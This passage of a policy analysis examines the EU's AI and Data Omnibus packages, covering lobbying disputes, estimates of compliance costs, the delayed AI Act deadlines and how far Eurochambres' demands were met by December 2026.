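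The EDPB and EDPS disagreed with noyb on AI training. noyb argued that the new article on "legitimate interest" would allow otherwise illegal uses of data, and that a right to object does little for people who do not know which companies hold their data. The two authorities considered the article unnecessary because the EDPB had confirmed in 2024 that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest. If they are right, the article would change the law less than noyb feared.

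The Data Omnibus would also let companies refuse or charge for a request for a copy of personal data if the person abuses this right for purposes other than data protection. noyb cited an employee who asks for working-time records in a dispute over unpaid hours. The authorities welcomed a clearer rule on abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intent rather than on whether the person had another purpose.

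### Consultation and the missing impact assessment

Liberties called the four-week call for evidence "little more than a box-ticking exercise", with less than two months left before the planned proposal. According to noyb, the Commission had also indicated that the data protection part would mainly concern cookie banners, and had planned to leave wider questions to the Digital fitness check. Liberties' reply fits this account, as it discusses cookies and record-keeping at length but not the definition of personal data.

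The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing the options and their likely effects. It described these amendments as targeted and technical, and published a staff working document instead. The EDPB and EDPS regretted the lack of a full assessment. In a November 2025 letter reported by Dachwitz (2025), 127 civil society organisations and trade unions rejected the description "technical streamlining" and called the plans an attempt to "covertly dismantle" protections. "Technical" is a reasonable word for merging incident report forms, but it is hard to defend for a change in what the GDPR covers.

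BusinessEurope replied that the Council's drafts were inconsistent because they removed the new definition for lack of an impact assessment but kept rules on automated consent signals, which had not had one either. This is a good argument for treating both provisions alike, though lawmakers could do that by assessing both. Eurochambres was closer to the critics on procedure. In February 2026 it had asked for longer calls for evidence and a proper study of the effects on SMEs before the Commission makes a proposal.

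### Who shaped the text

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, compares eight changes proposed by the Commission with papers from large technology firms and their associations. Seven closely match industry positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl considered insurers' lobbying decisive for the eighth, on automated decisions.

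Some of the matches are closer than others:

| Subject | Lobby request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data for bias testing | Google: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allow it for all AI systems and models, with safeguards |
| Registration of exempt systems | Dot Europe: abolish it | Abolish it |
| Start of high-risk duties | DIGITALEUROPE: at least 12 months after standards are published | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with fixed latest dates |
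| Requests for personal data | Google: allow refusal if a reply takes disproportionate effort | Allow refusal if the person abuses the right |

The comparison shows that the papers resemble the Commission's text, but not that they influenced it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl chose papers mainly from the technology industry, so they could not show whether other groups had asked for the same things. Eurochambres' 2024 request for central incident reporting also closely resembles the Commission's text. noyb itself thought it unclear where the pressure had come from, and named the German government as the only driving force for which there was written proof.

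The evidence on business access to the Commission is stronger. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) cites a later Corporate Europe Observatory report on the Commission's whole simplification agenda. In 2025, the 13 commissioners involved held 84% of their meetings with business groups and 7.8% with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for simplification, held 182 of his 184 meetings with business. The figures do not show how many of these meetings concerned digital law.

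On the day of the proposal, BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) attributed the package to "legitimate and long-standing demands from European business owners" and denied that the Commission was yielding to external pressure. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied to Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms are a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies, and that each member has one vote. Members with equal votes may still differ in how much they draft positions and how many staff they have to promote them, but manufacturers and energy firms clearly have their own reasons to want simpler rules.

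### Where the criticism touches Eurochambres

The July 2025 letter, Liberties' reply, BEUC's position paper, noyb's statement and the Corporate Europe Observatory analysis do not mention Eurochambres. Liberties argued against requests from BusinessEurope, the German digital association Bitkom and the technology lobby ITI. Corporate Europe Observatory focused on Google, Microsoft, Meta and associations that have large technology firms as members.

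Several of their objections nevertheless apply to Eurochambres' requests. Eurochambres had asked for relief for small mid-caps, the companies just above the SME limit, and BEUC opposed extending the AI Act's SME reliefs to them. BEUC argued that duties should depend on a system's risk rather than its maker's size, and that small firms would face better-resourced competitors with the same privileges. Liberties wanted providers to report serious AI incidents to every relevant authority themselves, whereas Eurochambres wanted companies to report a cyberattack once and the authorities to share that report.

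There was more agreement on GDPR paperwork. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed a longer deadline and a higher threshold for reporting data breaches, both close to Eurochambres' 2024 requests. Liberties accepted a clarification that companies need to keep records only of high-risk processing, but not a blanket exemption for firms with up to 750 employees. noyb called paperwork the main problem for European businesses and criticised the Commission for creating loopholes for large companies instead of reducing paperwork.

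None of the five publications discusses moving machinery and other product sectors to Section B of Annex I. The Commission had not proposed the move, and four of the publications, along with BEUC's paper, appeared before the March 2026 statement in which Eurochambres backed it.

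## Where the two sides disagree and what lawmakers decided

The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems would have started. The Data Omnibus was still pending in December.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on the AI Omnibus on 13 March. Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Trilogues, the negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission on a final text, began the same day. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, expected the last one on 28 April, but negotiators did not reach a political agreement until May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

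### Whether companies needed more time

Both sides agreed that the harmonised standards were late. According to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, the European standards bodies were planning about 35 standards for the AI Act in early 2025, and a company needs 6–12 months to put just one into practice. Most were due at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, which would have left seven months at best before the August deadline. The 6–12 month estimate comes from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which is based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral. These organisations had an interest in a later deadline, but the standards did slip further. In *AI standards crucial for AI Act compliance* (2026), ICTRecht expected several to reach public consultation only during 2026, and in May the European Commission still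 described them as unfinished.

Part of the reason for the delay is technical. A test of whether a steel hook can hold two tonnes should give the same result each time. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that AI systems are less predictable and depend on their data, and that methods for evaluating them are not yet mature. These difficulties make it less likely that industry was mainly to blame, as the critics had claimed, but do not rule it out.

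Small firms had a somewhat different problem. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the two bills, reports that 77.5% of companies developing AI named the high-risk timetable as their main difficulty in one consultation. In the Commission's SME panel, only 18% named access to standards, guidance or similar tools, while 30% were unsure about the Act's scope and which rules applied. The delay gives a staffing agency sixteen more months, but does not help it work out whether its CV software counts as high-risk.

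National authorities were late too. The Commission expected the resulting costs to companies to be mostly indirect, for example if they had to wait for an assessment body or hire one in another member state. Lawmakers dealt with that problem separately by allowing bodies that already check products under EU safety law to assess the AI in them as well, under certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

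The adopted AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), drops the Commission's conditional mechanism for setting start dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, whether or not the standards are ready. SMEunited had wanted the dates to depend on standards. The technology lobby CCIA Europe had proposed the two dates that became law, according to Niestadt. BEUC opposed the delay but had asked that any extension be unconditional.

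These were also the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal, so companies got the longest delay on offer. The link to standards could only have brought the dates forward, so removing it did not disadvantage companies, but it took away the chance of an earlier start for the people the Act protects.

Whether the extra time is enough depends on when the standards bodies finish their work. A company that needs 6–12 months to apply a standard would need the finished text between December 2026 and June 2027 to meet the Annex III deadline. The regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time", but attaches no consequence if the Commission fails to do so.

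### What compliance costs

The joint statement that Eurochambres signed in March 2026 put an SME's initial costs at up to €319,000 and attributed the figure to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Niestadt gives a maximum of €10,000 from the same assessment. The lower figure is for one AI system at a company that already follows normal business practice, and covers work on data, documentation and information for users. It excludes the cost of setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

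The higher figure seems to come from a study that outside contractors wrote to support the assessment. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl, cited that study for a figure of €320,000 in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), published the day after the joint statement. The think tank CEPS, one of the contractors, had explained the numbers in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It estimated that an entirely new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Only a company with no such system would pay the full amount. The maintenance estimate is less than half of the €150,000 a year in the joint statement.

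So both figures can be right for different companies. A start-up that sells recruitment software may have to build a quality management system from nothing. A maker of medical devices normally has one already, so the €319,000 figure applies least well to the regulated product sectors for which the signatories wanted relief. Lawmakers reduced this cost for small firms. The Act had allowed only microenterprises to set up a simplified quality management system, and the AI Omnibus extends this option to all SMEs. The Commission thought that about 7,000 more companies might benefit, but did not estimate the savings.

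The €600,000 from the German AI Association's study is harder to defend as an initial cost, because about two-thirds of it would recur every year. It includes €300,000 in annual operating costs, according to Bonefeld-Dahl, in addition to the certification and staff costs that the joint statement lists, and the €100,000 for staff is also annual. Bonefeld-Dahl's further €150,000 a year may count some of these recurring costs twice. Certification would not apply to everyone, either. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, currently come under the Act's rules for outside assessment, so the recruitment start-up could check its own product.

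The €500 billion a year covers all regulation, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the AI Act. Bonefeld-Dahl gives DIGITALEUROPE's separate estimates of €3.3 billion a year for the AI Act, €60.2 billion for cybersecurity rules and €235 million for data sharing under the Data Act. If these are roughly right, the AI Act accounts for less than 1% of the total, and cybersecurity rules cost about 18 times as much as the Act. That would support the priorities in Eurochambres' December 2024 list, which covered cyber-incident reporting at length and did not mention the AI Act.

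The Commission's figures for savings have weaknesses of their own. It estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year:

| Proposed change | Commission's calculation | Saving per year | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | No, softened instead |
| Delay the high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Yes, with fixed dates |
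| Extend SME reliefs to small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Yes |
| End registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | No, simplified instead |

More than half of the maximum depends on an assumed cost of €1,000 per company for AI literacy. The European Commission had surveyed companies about this cost, but large firms were overrepresented among the replies, so it used a lower figure. It did not explain why it chose €1,000.

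The 34% is the extra cost of complying without standards, taken from the same survey, which drew 44 replies. Of those who answered the question, a fifth expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% by 50–80%, and 27% by 20–50%. The other 40% gave no estimate. The average comes to 34% if one uses 80% for the top group, takes the midpoints of the other two, and counts those who gave no estimate as expecting no increase. Excluding those without an estimate would raise it to about 57%. But the respondents had chosen to take part and had good reason to stress their costs. The saving also lasts only as long as the standards are missing.

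The table leaves out how a delay harms other people. The Commission accepted that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights and considered this proportionate, but did not estimate the value of those benefits.

### Machinery, medical devices and other products

The joint statement called for moving product sectors to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, but lawmakers moved only one of them, machinery.

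Even for machinery, the AI requirements will largely survive. The EU regulation obliges the Commission to add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect its rules, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A company that makes a press with a hand-detecting camera will therefore deal with one law instead of two, but will probably still have to show that its training images include gloved hands.

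Medical devices, toys, lifts, radio equipment and the other products in Section A remain directly subject to the AI Act, but their makers get narrower relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a sector's own law already gives equal or better protection, and which AI Act duties it will limit there. For instance, if medical device law already required equivalent technical records, the Commission could limit the matching duty in the AI Act. The Commission may not lower the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

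Fewer products will count as high-risk because lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition excludes software that only shortens waiting times for a lift, unless a failure could endanger someone, but still covers software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger. A product that needs an outside check solely because of radio interference also no longer meets the test for high-risk status, which should help makers of connected devices.

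The evidence on the need for a wider move was thin. Bonefeld-Dahl argued that there had been "no red flags" in these sectors, but cited no data on accidents or faults. Her best example was a manufacturer whose safety light barriers kept shutting down production at night because animals set them off. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. The costs may well have been too high, but a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could cause a serious injury, so it makes sense to test such a system's accuracy and training data. Bonefeld-Dahl's list of burdens also includes a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires and which would remain after a move to Section B.

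Lawmakers held that the AI Act covers risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour without duplicating product law. But they also provided for cases where the two overlap, and promised guidelines by August 2027 on how to combine the paperwork. Their decision gives the Commission considerable discretion. Eurochambres had asked in February for limits on this kind of delegated power, but the relief it sought a month later now depends on that power.

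The dispute over medical devices may return. According to Niestadt, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that a revision of medical device law could stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying to those products.

### Which safeguards survived

The critics' clearest success was on the registration requirement. Civil society groups asked lawmakers in February 2026 to restore it, and the data protection authorities and the doctors' committee also wanted to keep it. The Commission's own estimates helped their case, since ending the requirement would have saved each company only €100 (two and a half hours per entry at €40 an hour).

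Under the adopted law, a provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk duties must still register it, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. For the software that puts CVs into a standard format, an outsider can see that the system exists and which exemption the company claims, but only an authority can ask for the full reasoning. Outsiders can therefore count exemptions, as BEUC wanted, but will find it harder to identify unjustified ones.

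On AI literacy, lawmakers compromised between the original duty to "ensure" that staff understand AI and the Commission's plan merely to encourage it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. For example, an employer that runs a sensible course on its new recruitment software complies even if one recruiter still misreads the scores, while an employer that offers no guidance breaks the rule. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

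Lawmakers also restored the word "strictly" to the rules on sensitive data. Developers and users of any AI system may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary. Except when providers of high-risk systems are carrying out their duties, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. This is close to the compromise the data protection authorities suggested. During the Commission's consultations, businesses had asked for the looser test of "necessary".

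Generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form. The Commission had proposed February 2027, and CCIA Europe had wanted six months beyond that.

The adopted law also contains a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to sell or use AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers the sale of general image generators if such output is foreseeable and their makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

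Lawmakers decided against the critics on three other points. They gave small mid-caps the reliefs that BEUC opposed, and they accepted the exemption for later units of high-risk models already on sale. Equality bodies must now request a provider's AI Act documents through a market surveillance authority, although they keep any powers under other laws to ask the company directly.

### The unfinished Data Omnibus

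Trilogues on the second bill, the Data Omnibus, had not begun in spring 2026, when those on the AI Omnibus were almost over. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, members of Parliament were still arguing over who should be responsible for the file and how to work on it.

The GDPR's rules therefore still apply, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, and companies may still have to report the same cyberattack under several laws.

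The critics may win the main dispute, over the definition of personal data, because the Council's drafts left out the new definition. Parliament would still have to agree. The single entry point for incident reports has wider support. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, strongly supported it in its opinion on the Digital Omnibus. The committee also wanted to limit mandatory data sharing under the Data Act to cases of strict necessity, which is closer to DIGITALEUROPE's position than to SMEunited's.

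The signatories of the joint statement had wanted to avoid this gap between the two bills. AI developers can already use sensitive data for bias testing under the new rules, but the proposed GDPR provisions on training and operating AI are not yet law. The gap probably does limited practical damage, since the data protection authorities already accept that developers can rely on legitimate interest.

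### What became of Eurochambres' demands

| Demand | Made or co-signed | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the AI Act's deadlines | Co-signed | Met |
| Use a separate bill for the delay | Co-signed | Refused; the delay is part of the AI Omnibus |
| Move regulated product sectors to Section B | Co-signed | Partly met; machinery only |
| Align the timetables of the two bills | Co-signed | Refused; only the AI Omnibus is law |
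| Align the GDPR and the AI Act on data for AI | Co-signed | Partly met; bias testing only |
| Create a category for firms just above the SME limit | Made | Partly met; reliefs under the AI Act |
| Report only high-risk data breaches, with weekends excluded from the deadline | Made | Pending; the bill offers 96 hours instead of the weekend rule |
| Report cyber incidents once, through a central point | Made | Pending |
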